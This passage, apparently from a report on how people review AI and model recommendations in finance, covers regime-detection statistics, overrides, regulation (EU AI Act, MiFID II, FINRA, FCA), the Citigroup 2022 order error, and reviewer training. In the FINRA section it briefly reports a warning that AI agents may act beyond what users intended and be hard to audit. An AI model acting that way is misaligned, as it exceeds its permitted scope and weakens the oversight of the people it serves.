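Pambukyan and Nersisyan also find that, when switches are rare and the regimes differ only in average return, even the best window of this kind makes about twice as many errors as the full Bayesian calculation. But that calculation requires assuming the exact shape of the returns, and this is the assumption that moved the answer from 90% to 29%.

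A failure that changes returns only slightly takes far longer to detect. Suppose the model's average return slips from +0.05% to −0.05% a day while its standard deviation stays at 0.5%. Identifying the regime correctly 95% of the time would require a window of about 270 days of returns, all from the same regime. A fund that waited that long would lose about 13%.

Experience with recessions is more encouraging. *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time* reports that regime-switching models recognised American turning points faster than the official dating committee, with few false alarms. But the committee is an easy benchmark, because it does not have to trade on its decisions and can take its time. Chauvet and Hamilton (2005) found in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* that even a model does better if it waits for one more quarter or month of data before calling a turning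 point. Hamilton warns in *Calling Recessions in Real Time* that the task is harder than many academics assume, partly because the relationships between economic variables change over time. Data revisions also make recessions hard to spot, but share prices are not revised.

### Evidence other than returns

Because it takes a long time to judge a model by its returns, a reviewer should also look at what might have caused the loss. For example, the reviewer can check whether the model's inputs are still within the range of its training data. This check should cover combinations of inputs as well as single figures, because the training data may include interest rates of 5% and unemployment of 8%, but never both at once.

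The links between assets may also have changed, as when shares and bonds begin to fall together. Correlations measured over short samples can mislead, though. If the true correlation between two assets is −0.3, a 20-day sample could easily show anything from −0.66 to +0.16. A reading of zero is therefore weak evidence of a change, but +0.5 is well outside that range and worth investigating.

Thin trading is another possible sign. A reviewer can see it when the gap between buying and selling prices widens or when small orders move the price. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) argues that standard change-detection methods react late because they respond only after the data they track has shifted. The paper looks for an earlier stage, in which trading conditions are getting worse but the decline is not yet visible.

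A change of policy can be the clearest sign that a model no longer fits the market, because it has a date and a published text. If a regulator announces that it will ban short selling from Monday, someone reviewing a model that shorts shares knows about the problem before the model loses any money.

Bayes' rule can combine this evidence with the loss, but the reviewer has to avoid counting the same thing twice, because large losses and thin trading tend to come together even when the model works. Suppose trading is unusually thin on 40% of days when the model has failed and on 4% of days when it works. Using that ten-to-one ratio would raise the probability of failure from 29% to 80%. But if trading is thin on 30% of the days when a working model loses 2%, the ratio is only 40 to 30, and the probability rises to 35%.

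Thin trading also raises the cost of leaving. If the cost of selling and buying back doubles to 0.6%, cutting no longer pays at a 35% probability, even if the failure lasts nearly four days.

A firm that monitors many indicators will have many false alarms. With 20 unrelated indicators that each give a false alarm on 5% of days, at least one will go off on 64% of days. The reviewer should decide beforehand which few indicators to rely on and estimate how often each gives a false alarm.

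### The broken leg

Sometimes one fact makes the calculation unnecessary. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should override the formula, which doesn't account for the injury. The short-selling ban is similar. If half of the model's trades are shorts, it cannot follow the strategy the firm tested from Monday onwards, whatever its recent returns.

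A good broken-leg override needs a nearly decisive fact that the reviewer can verify and the model lacks. A fraud investigation announced an hour ago might qualify for a trade in that company's shares. A feeling that the market is nervous would not, nor would a price fall that the model has already taken into account.

Meehl himself came to criticize how people use this argument. In 1989, he, Dawes and Faust wrote that clinicians left to their own judgement "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", according to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers. The three concluded that people were more accurate overall when they relied only on the statistical prediction.

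This can happen to a competent reviewer because real broken legs are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations involve one. A reviewer recognises nine of them, but also sees an exception in 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 overrides, or 15%, are for a good reason. Overrides of a yes-or-no recommendation have to be right more than half the time to improve accuracy, so the reviewer may remember the nine successes and still be making the results less accurate than the model alone.

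### Which adjustments helped in practice

Research on company sales forecasts helps show when people should depart from a model. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, where software predicted demand for each product and planners could change the figure. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

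An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), covers a retailer and manufacturers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, while the retailer's changed about one in ten. The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners changed.

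| Type of adjustment | Median error before | Median error after | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the median error, and their direction was right no more often than chance. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved the typical forecast, but some were so excessive that the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between upward and downward adjustments to optimism.

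The planners also chose the right direction more often when they made large changes. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and colleagues think that planners made large changes when they had reliable information, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they were less sure. If so, a reviewer with weak information should leave the forecast alone, because making the same change larger would not help.

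This supports the broken-leg rule, but the comparison with markets is loose. A planner may know about a promotion months before it begins, while a fund's reviewer often reads the same news as everyone else. Planners hoped for high sales, but a reviewer who has just watched a model lose 2% may be too pessimistic, so the success of planners' downward adjustments doesn't suggest that selling after a loss is usually right. A partial sale to limit a loss also differs from a small forecast adjustment because it can make sense even when the reviewer has no better forecast than the model.

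### Limits agreed in advance

A reviewer in the middle of a loss has little time to choose a distribution or argue about the cost of trading. The firm can do this work beforehand and agree on limits that trigger a review or a cut. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, points out that estimating the probability of a regime change does not tell an investor when to act on it. Engelund treats the decision as a balance between two costs:

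total cost = *b* × probability of a false alarm + *c* × average delay in detecting a real change

In the running example, *b* would be about 0.3%, the cost of selling and buying back, and *c* would be about 0.5% for each day the fund holds a failed model. A simple limit on the daily loss shows the trade-off. These figures use the Student t distribution for a working model and assume that a failure lasts five days.

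| Daily loss that triggers a review | How often a working model triggers it | Share of five-day failures that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every 56 trading days | 90% |
| 1.5% | Every 158 trading days | 77% |
| 2% | Every 348 trading days | 58% |
| 3% | Every 1,100 trading days | 22% |

If the limit only starts a review, the firm can set it at 1%, since a false alarm wastes only a few hours of work. If it triggers an automatic sale, the limit should probably be higher. Automatic sales also carry the risk that other funds with similar limits will sell at the same moment.

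Engelund's results suggest that a fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. In a model where volatility varies, the probability at which an investor should act depends on how volatile the market is. In simulations, a method that took such uncertainty into account did better than simpler rules. A firm may still prefer a fixed limit, because reviewers can understand it and cannot easily find reasons to ignore it.

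### Keeping a record of overrides

Banks use models to estimate expected credit losses, the money they set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. When the Covid pandemic began, they had to override many of these models at short notice and adjust the estimates by hand, because the models had not been built for such a sudden shock and government support was keeping many borrowers solvent. Saporta (2021) described the results in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, a letter from the Prudential Regulation Authority to the finance chiefs of the British banks it supervises.

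In June 2020, the adjustments reduced the models' loss estimates by an average of about 9%. The estimates reflected a terrible economic outlook, but the banks judged that government support would prevent many of the losses. A year later, the adjustments increased the estimates by an average of about 21%. The outlook had improved and few borrowers were behind on their payments, but the banks thought past support had made borrowers look healthier than they were.

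Both adjustments were based on a plausible broken leg, because the models' data included no support on that scale. But individual banks' adjustments in June 2020 ranged from a cut of more than 30% to an increase of 73%. Some of that spread must reflect differences in their models and loans, and some probably reflects differences in judgement. Saporta's letter does not compare the adjusted estimates with later losses, so it is better evidence of how banks managed their overrides than of whether the overrides were right.

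It found several weaknesses in how banks did so. Routine checks on the models lagged behind events and missed the full scale of the problem. Banks based many adjustments on improvised data and models outside their usual controls, and some postponed independent reviews of their models to free up staff for the adjustments. Only one bank had identified which of its models had probably passed their "breaking point", partly by comparing current economic scenarios with those used to build the models. Saporta recommended that banks define a breaking point for each model and watch for signs that the economy had passed it.

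Few banks had analysed whether the odd results came from temporary distortions in the data or from lasting faults in the models. Without that analysis, a bank cannot know when to remove an adjustment, and Saporta was concerned that some would remove theirs too early. The problem outlasted the pandemic. According to Banco de España, the European Central Bank reviewed how banks calculate and govern these adjustments in 2024.

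A useful record would therefore include what started the override and what should end it. In the running example, the reviewer might write that the model recommended keeping $100 million invested, that two losses had raised the probability of failure to 64%, and that the fund was cutting to $50 million. The entry would also give the distribution and trading cost behind the decision, any facts the model lacked, a condition for buying back, such as the probability of failure falling below 9%, and a date for reviewing the decision if that condition had not been met.

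The reviewer should write all this before the outcome is known, since people easily remember a lucky guess as a well-founded judgement. The firm should then keep calculating what the model would have earned without the override, although a simulated return leaves out how the fund's own trades would have affected prices. One model may need only an override or two a year, so a firm will probably have to combine records from many models to tell whether its reviewers are helping. Saporta similarly recommended that banks compare their loss estimates, both before and after manual adjustments, with actual losses.

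## What regulators require of the person who checks

Saporta's letter set out what the supervisor expected of British banks, but it created no new rules. Much of what regulators have written about people who check AI is similar guidance. It describes good practice and tends to matter when an inspector asks questions or something has already gone wrong, whereas a regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule.

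Most of the binding rules predate today's AI. They apply to activities, such as advising clients or trading by algorithm, so the legal requirements for a reviewer depend on what the AI recommends.

### Loan ratings

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The list therefore covers a model that rates someone applying for a car loan but not one that rates a limited company.

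Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the passivity that worried Kahneman and Klein. Article 26 requires the bank using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

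None of these duties binds a bank yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

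Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers ordinary uses, such as a broker's research assistant, as well as high-risk ones. The original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required firms to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Under the Omnibus, firms must still take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). A bank could probably satisfy Article 4 with a course that some of its reviewers fail, but from December 2027 Article 26 should stop it from putting those reviewers in charge of consumer loan ratings.

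American banks have guidance instead. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 text on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI, such as a neural network that predicts defaults. It excludes generative AI, such as a language model that drafts loan memos, and AI agents, because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including these newer kinds, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

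The new guidance keeps the 2011 idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to make the bank act. Suppose a model that predicts defaults has no training data from a period of high interest rates. An analyst on the team that built it may see the problem but have a reason to hide it, because delaying the launch could mean losing a bonus. A consultant has no such conflict, but the bank may ignore the consultant's advice to restrict the model until the developers fix it.

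Effective challenge is directed at the model, so a loan officer who overrides a single rating is not performing it. Records of overrides can still contribute to effective challenge, because a cluster of successful overrides may reveal a fault in the model. The regulators also recommend comparing a model's output with later outcomes. Where the model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, they suggest using the results to test that judgement too.

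This guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, but by then the bank may already have made bad loans.

### Trades

Trading and investment recommendations are not listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 do not cover them. In July 2026 the European Commission was still drafting guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but guidelines can only interpret the list.

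MiFID II, an older law that governs investment services in the EU, has detailed rules for algorithmic trading. Firms must employ enough staff with technical knowledge of the trading systems, how to test and monitor them, the strategies behind them and the firm's legal obligations. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Risk and compliance staff must also be able to follow up automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the traders if an algorithm is disrupting the market, a requirement that resembles effective challenge but is binding.

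The rules also require a kill switch, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or direct contact at all times with someone who does. Before sending an order, the firm must automatically check its price, value and volume against limits. It may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

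These rules apply when a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing or size, with little or no human involvement. If an AI suggests buying a share and a trader places the order by hand, the rules probably do not apply. If the trader approves the suggestion and passes it to an algorithm that splits the order into smaller pieces, the rules cover that algorithm. They protect the market from faulty orders, but they do not require anyone to check whether the share was worth buying in either case, so they do little to protect a fund from a poor recommendation.

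### Research notes and investment advice

Rules on advice deal more directly with the quality of the recommendation. Under MiFID II, people who advise clients must have the necessary knowledge and competence, and a firm remains fully responsible for whether its advice suits the client even if an automated system produced it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, from December 2025, has a section on generative AI. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, describes practices for brokers to consider, such as monitoring what the AI produces, keeping logs, recording which model version they used, having a person review the output, and training staff. FINRA warns that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended and be hard to audit. According to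 the consultancy iason, FINRA advises firms to consider restricting agents' access and tracking their actions.

FINRA's report creates no new rules but shows what inspectors will look for, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* points out. The binding rule is FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires brokers to supervise their staff under written procedures and make reasonable efforts to ensure that supervisors are qualified by experience or training. FINRA expects brokers to adapt those procedures to the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). A broker that let an unqualified supervisor approve AI-written research could therefore break Rule 3110.

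American investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, explained these duties in a 2019 interpretation that applies whatever technology an adviser uses. The duty of care includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who passes on an AI's stock pick without checking the debt figure behind it could breach this duty even if the share price rises.

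Under the duty of loyalty, advisers must not put their own interests ahead of the client's and must fully disclose conflicts of interest. If a firm's AI favours funds that pay the firm more, a reviewer who looks only at expected returns may miss the conflict. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed at such conflicts in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Who answers for a failure

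Britain relies heavily on holding named executives accountable. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the senior manager responsible for that area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to fully understand the AI they answer for, though some have objected to holding them accountable without that understanding.

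The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July and led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. According to the law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), Mills concluded that the accountability regime still works for the first three. *Mills Review findings*, a blog post by the software vendor Aveni, adds that when people are approvers or observers, it becomes hard to show that they have meaningful control.

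At the consultant stage, the AI compares options and recommends one. A reviewer who approves 200 recommendations a day may be at this stage on paper but closer to an approver in practice.

The Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA's board, not rules for firms, and it does not cover wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another. It recommends that the FCA clarify what it expects of managers as AI becomes more autonomous. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples shed little light on what the FCA expects. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms that develop or use AI agents.

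Parliament may also loosen the regime. A bill to remove some of its more prescriptive requirements was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they call for clear accountability and for controls in proportion to the risk. Firms also remain accountable for AI they buy from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the parts on oversight take effect in October 2027, and those on staff capability and controls over each system a year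 later. Breaching the guidelines is not an offence, but the central bank can take a breach into account when it assesses a firm's risk.

The table compares what these texts demand. Reviewers' time gets the least attention.

| Text | Binding? | Knowledge | Authority | Time or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Competence and training | To reverse the output or stop the system | "Necessary support" |
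| MiFID II, algorithmic trading | Yes | Systems, strategies and legal duties | To challenge traders | Enough skilled staff |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes | Experience or training | To supervise staff | No set time |
| US advisers' duties | Yes | Reasonable investigation of the investment | Not specified | No set time |
| US bank guidance on models | No | Expertise in models | To bring about changes | No set time |
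| UK senior managers regime | Yes | Understanding of risks in their area | Responsibility for the area | "Reasonable steps" |
| Singapore's guidelines | No | Capability to use AI | Clear accountability | Enough capacity |

A regulator would struggle to set a minimum number of minutes per file, because a simple loan needs less time than a complicated one. But if Xue and colleagues are right that stretched analysts became less accurate because they had too little attention, a firm could meet every knowledge requirement in the table and still have its files reviewed poorly.

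### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. The trader had to confirm that an order assembled by software made sense, which is much the same task as reviewing an AI's proposed trades, although no AI recommendation was involved in this case.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket worth $444 billion.

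The trader did check the size, but in only one of several fields on the screen. A price feed had failed, and the software had filled in a price of −1, so that field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total.

At 8:56 am a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot bypass. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, without scrolling down. One of them, at the bottom of the list, flagged baskets worth more than $100 million, but it omitted the basket's value because of the missing data. A second box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

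The orders began reaching the trading algorithm at 8:56:40, so the trader got through both boxes in less than a minute. Reading the warnings at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Trader's intention | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by automatic limits before trading | $255 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
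| Suspended by automatic limits during trading | $163 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic limits did far more than the human checks to contain the error. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which also helped. At 9:07 the trader, checking a junior colleague's booking, noticed a large, fast-growing position that should not have been there, and cancelled the orders about three minutes later. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

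Two teams should have caught the error sooner. The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market dropped, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

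The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after discounts for settling. Although a person had typed in the order, the firm broke British rules on algorithmic trading, among others, because its systems had failed to stop the order.

Both regulators criticised how easily traders could click through the pop-up. It had reached the right person, who had the authority to cancel everything with one click, so it would have met many of the requirements in the earlier table. But the one fact that mattered was hard to find among hundreds of lines. A single message giving the basket's total value would probably have been more useful than all 711 warnings.

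Some of the limits were also out of date. One suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when Covid made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. Like the British banks' pandemic adjustments, the increase was a reasonable response to unusual conditions but needed a review date. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders had changed an order-size limit in another system 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

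The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion at the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the error.

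## Training people to check AI recommendations

Citigroup could prevent another mistaken order by putting a limit in its software, but a limit can't show whether a share is worth buying or a borrower will repay, so firms still need people with the skill to question a model's answer. CFA Institute, which runs the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, has asked employers which skills they want and added AI to its courses. Its material is a good guide to what the investment industry teaches, but it offers little direct evidence that this teaching helps people catch a model's mistakes.

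### What employers ask for

According to CFA Institute's *What employers want* (2026), employers mention computing and AI skills more often than any other technical requirement. They want these skills partly so that employees can check AI's work. Someone who knows Python can review code an AI has written, and someone who knows Excel can audit a financial model an AI has built. An analyst who can't follow the model's formulas may not notice that it subtracts the same interest payment twice.

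CFA Institute's *How investment managers are addressing the AI skills gap* (2026) warns that people who are familiar with AI from their private lives may overestimate their proficiency at work and ask for advanced training when they still need the basics. Some employers have the opposite problem, because their staff hesitate to upload company data even to tools built for it. Employers also fear that future staff will lack the data science skills to recognise an AI tool's limits and biases.

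These are impressions from conversations between employers and CFA Institute's business development team, and the institute sells courses in these skills. But the warning about overconfidence fits the FCA's credit experiment, in which people who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt surer of themselves and performed worse. Overconfidence also means that a firm can't choose its reviewers by asking who is good with AI. Whitney Coggeshall, a director at CFA Institute, says it is very difficult to work out who has which skills, and to what degree.

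### What the courses teach

300Hours' *CFA Curriculum Changes 2026* reports no changes to Level I of the three-level CFA exams. It lists one change to Level II, the removal of a learning outcome on neural networks from the machine-learning module.

The larger changes apply to exams from February 2027. CFA Institute (2026) has added a Level I module on financial data science, AI and large language models, which it says will give candidates the "vocabulary and conceptual grounding" to engage with these topics.

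CFA Institute (2026) also describes new material on simulating returns and weighting scenarios by probability, which could help a reviewer as much as the AI module. The AI module appears to be one of 11 in quantitative methods, a topic that makes up 11% to 14% of the Level I exam, according to *Navigating the CFA® Program* (Sanders, 2026). If the 11 modules counted equally, AI would account for about 1% of the exam.

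Level II candidates can get more practice from CFA Institute's *Python, Data Science & AI*, a course of 10 to 20 hours. They download company accounts, clean the data, train models to forecast changes in earnings per share, and measure how well they perform. Someone who has seen their own model fail on new data will probably find it easier to doubt a vendor's backtest. But the candidates test models against known results, while a reviewer has to judge a single recommendation, usually from someone else's model, before the outcome is known.

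Sanders, a senior director at CFA Institute, lists using generative AI in research among the industry's priority skills and tells candidates that its outputs "require scrutiny". Sanders also expects jobs to shift from building forecasts to interpreting what technology produces. That could make scrutiny harder to learn, because many analysts learn where forecasts go wrong by building them.

CFA Institute's *How AI is changing entry-level jobs and training in the investment industry* (2025) reports that JPMorgan has required generative AI training for every new employee since 2024, and that Citi began teaching most of its workforce to write prompts in September 2025. Staff at two other firms describe their training but don't say whether trained staff catch more errors. Zap Cheng of FIS, a financial technology company, says that adding AI lessons meant cutting back a little on subjects such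 as project management. Maxim Tambling of the fund manager Vanguard expects AI to free up time for learning, and says the firm has approved a three-year plan for more in-person practice of soft skills.

### Analysts who avoid AI

Training can lead people to use AI more without making them better at judging it. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) surveyed 190 stock analysts at 140 firms. Only 58% used AI at least "a little", and the average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal).

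Analysts' most common concern was accuracy or bias, which 55% mentioned. About 54% lacked technical expertise or support from their firm, and 35% had trouble finding a suitable use. Only 17% had received any AI training from their firm in the previous two years. The analysts with training used AI more, though those who already liked AI may have been more likely to take a course.

Some of this caution was sensible. In follow-up interviews, analysts described tools that had summarised information incorrectly. An analyst who avoids AI can't over-rely on it, but also gets no practice finding its mistakes.

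In a Brunswick Group survey reported in Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026), 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research, and 46% said they had become more likely to skip companies' earnings calls and read AI summaries instead. An investor who skips the call will find it hard to notice what the summary left out. These investors seem less cautious than the respondents to the earlier survey, but the two surveys asked different groups, so they don't measure a trend.

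### Why market results teach so slowly

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise include quick, clear feedback, which markets rarely provide. Suppose a reviewer overrides two AI recommendations a week and is right 55% of the time, while a guesser would be right half the time. After a year, the skilled reviewer should have been right in about 57 of 104 overrides. Nearly one guesser in five would do at least that well by luck. The skilled reviewer also has an 18% chance of being right in half or fewer, and might then wrongly conclude that their method doesn't work.

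A standard formula gives the number of overrides needed to tell the two apart:

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the guesser's success rate of 0.5, and *p*₁ is the skilled reviewer's rate of 0.55. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 gives a guesser only a 5% chance of passing the test, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives the skilled reviewer an 80% chance. The calculation is then:

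*n* = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497)² / 0.05² ≈ 616

The pass mark is 329 correct overrides out of 616. At two a week, the test takes almost six years. Greater skill shows up much sooner:

| Share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Time at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,860 | 37 years |
| 55% | about 616 | 6 years |
| 60% | about 153 | 18 months |
| 70% | about 37 | 4 months |

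These figures assume that the overrides are independent. If each week's two overrides concern related shares and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer with a 55% success rate needs about 924 overrides, which would take nearly nine years. By then the firm will probably have replaced the model, and the market may have changed. If a firm tests 20 reviewers who are all guessing, it should still expect one to pass.

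### Practice with faster feedback

A firm can give reviewers more feedback by having them practise on cases where it already knows the answer. The relevant experiments mostly measured people's judgement without trying to improve it, so they are better evidence of what reviewers should practise than of how much practice helps.

**Past cases with hidden outcomes.** Reviewers can practise quickly on past cases. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each German banker made 20 judgements in about ten minutes, on loans that had already been repaid or defaulted. A more careful reviewer might take five minutes per case. If that reviewer departed from the AI on 30% of cases, as the bankers did, 616 overrides would take about 2,050 cases and 170 hours, or a little over three hours a week for a year.

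The trainer should hide names and dates from old cases, because a reviewer who recognises a famous bankruptcy already knows the outcome, which is the human equivalent of look-ahead bias. Choosing cases at random also helps, since the most memorable cases tend to be ones where the model failed badly. Even with a good set of old cases, reviewers learn only the patterns of the period those cases come from.

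The FCA's experiment included planted errors, though its participants were consumers. Nearly all of them caught a false record, but at most about half challenged a decision that ignored a large income. Training exercises should therefore include plenty of faulty reasoning as well as wrong figures.

Trainers have to interpret scores carefully because practice sets usually contain far more errors than real work. Suppose a reviewer challenges 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of sound ones. If half the recommendations in the exercise are wrong, 75% of the reviewer's challenges will be right. If the AI is wrong only 20% of the time at work, 100 recommendations will produce 12 correct challenges and 16 mistaken ones, so only 43% will be right. A reviewer who did well in training would then make the results less accurate than the AI's recommendations alone.

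A firm can test reviewers more realistically by planting a few errors in their everyday work, provided it can remove every one before any money moves. Three a week would make 156 in a year, enough to estimate the share a reviewer catches to within about 8 percentage points.

People may also spot an error but keep quiet. European rules require formal authority to challenge traders, but a junior employee who has it may still not want to contradict a senior one. A trainer can test this by having a senior colleague endorse a planted error and seeing who objects.

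A trainer could simulate a crisis by replaying market prices from August 2007 one day at a time, with the dates changed. By Thursday night, Khandani and Lo's simulated fund with 8:1 leverage has lost a quarter of its capital, and the trainee must decide what to do before seeing Friday's prices. Friday should sometimes bring the rebound that actually happened and sometimes another large loss, so that trainees don't learn that holding on always works.

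A rehearsal can also show whether people will pass on a warning, as Citigroup's covering desk failed to do. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025) recommends using scenario analysis to train teams to challenge AI outputs, but this is advice rather than an experimental result. Practice seems more likely to speed up a team's response than to help it predict how a new crisis will end.

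The German bankers and the Korean pension savers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and many still revised their answers towards the AI's. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows whether recording a forecast first makes people more independent.

It does let a firm measure how far reviewers move toward the AI's forecast. If a reviewer forecasts a price of $120, the AI forecasts $100 and the reviewer settles on $108, they have moved 60% of the way. In the earlier example of combining forecasts, the best weight on the AI was 68%. A reviewer in that example who usually moved only 30% of the way would be relying on the AI too little, and could see this from the record.

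**Scored probabilities.** A reviewer can write "70% chance of a loss" instead of "this trade looks risky". The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

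Suppose a reviewer says 80% each time, but the events happen only 60% of the time. The average score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Saying 60% would have scored 0.24. With the same standards as the test of overrides, detecting overconfidence this large takes about 30 independent forecasts, compared with 616 for a small amount of skill.

Professional forecasters tied with the best AI systems in a Metaculus contest that mostly covered subjects outside finance. This shows how good people who are scored on their forecasts can be. But Metaculus presumably picks people who already forecast well, so the contest doesn't show how much they learned from being scored.

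### When AI does the junior work

CFA Institute's *AI in Finance* (2026) gives the example of an AI that collects details of executives' pay from company filings. The analyst no longer has to copy the figures into a table and can spend the time questioning the output and correcting errors. This should work well for an analyst who has already read a hundred such filings. A new recruit may never read that many, and so may not recognize a suspicious figure.

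The best evidence on this problem comes from outside finance. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a test without the assistant.

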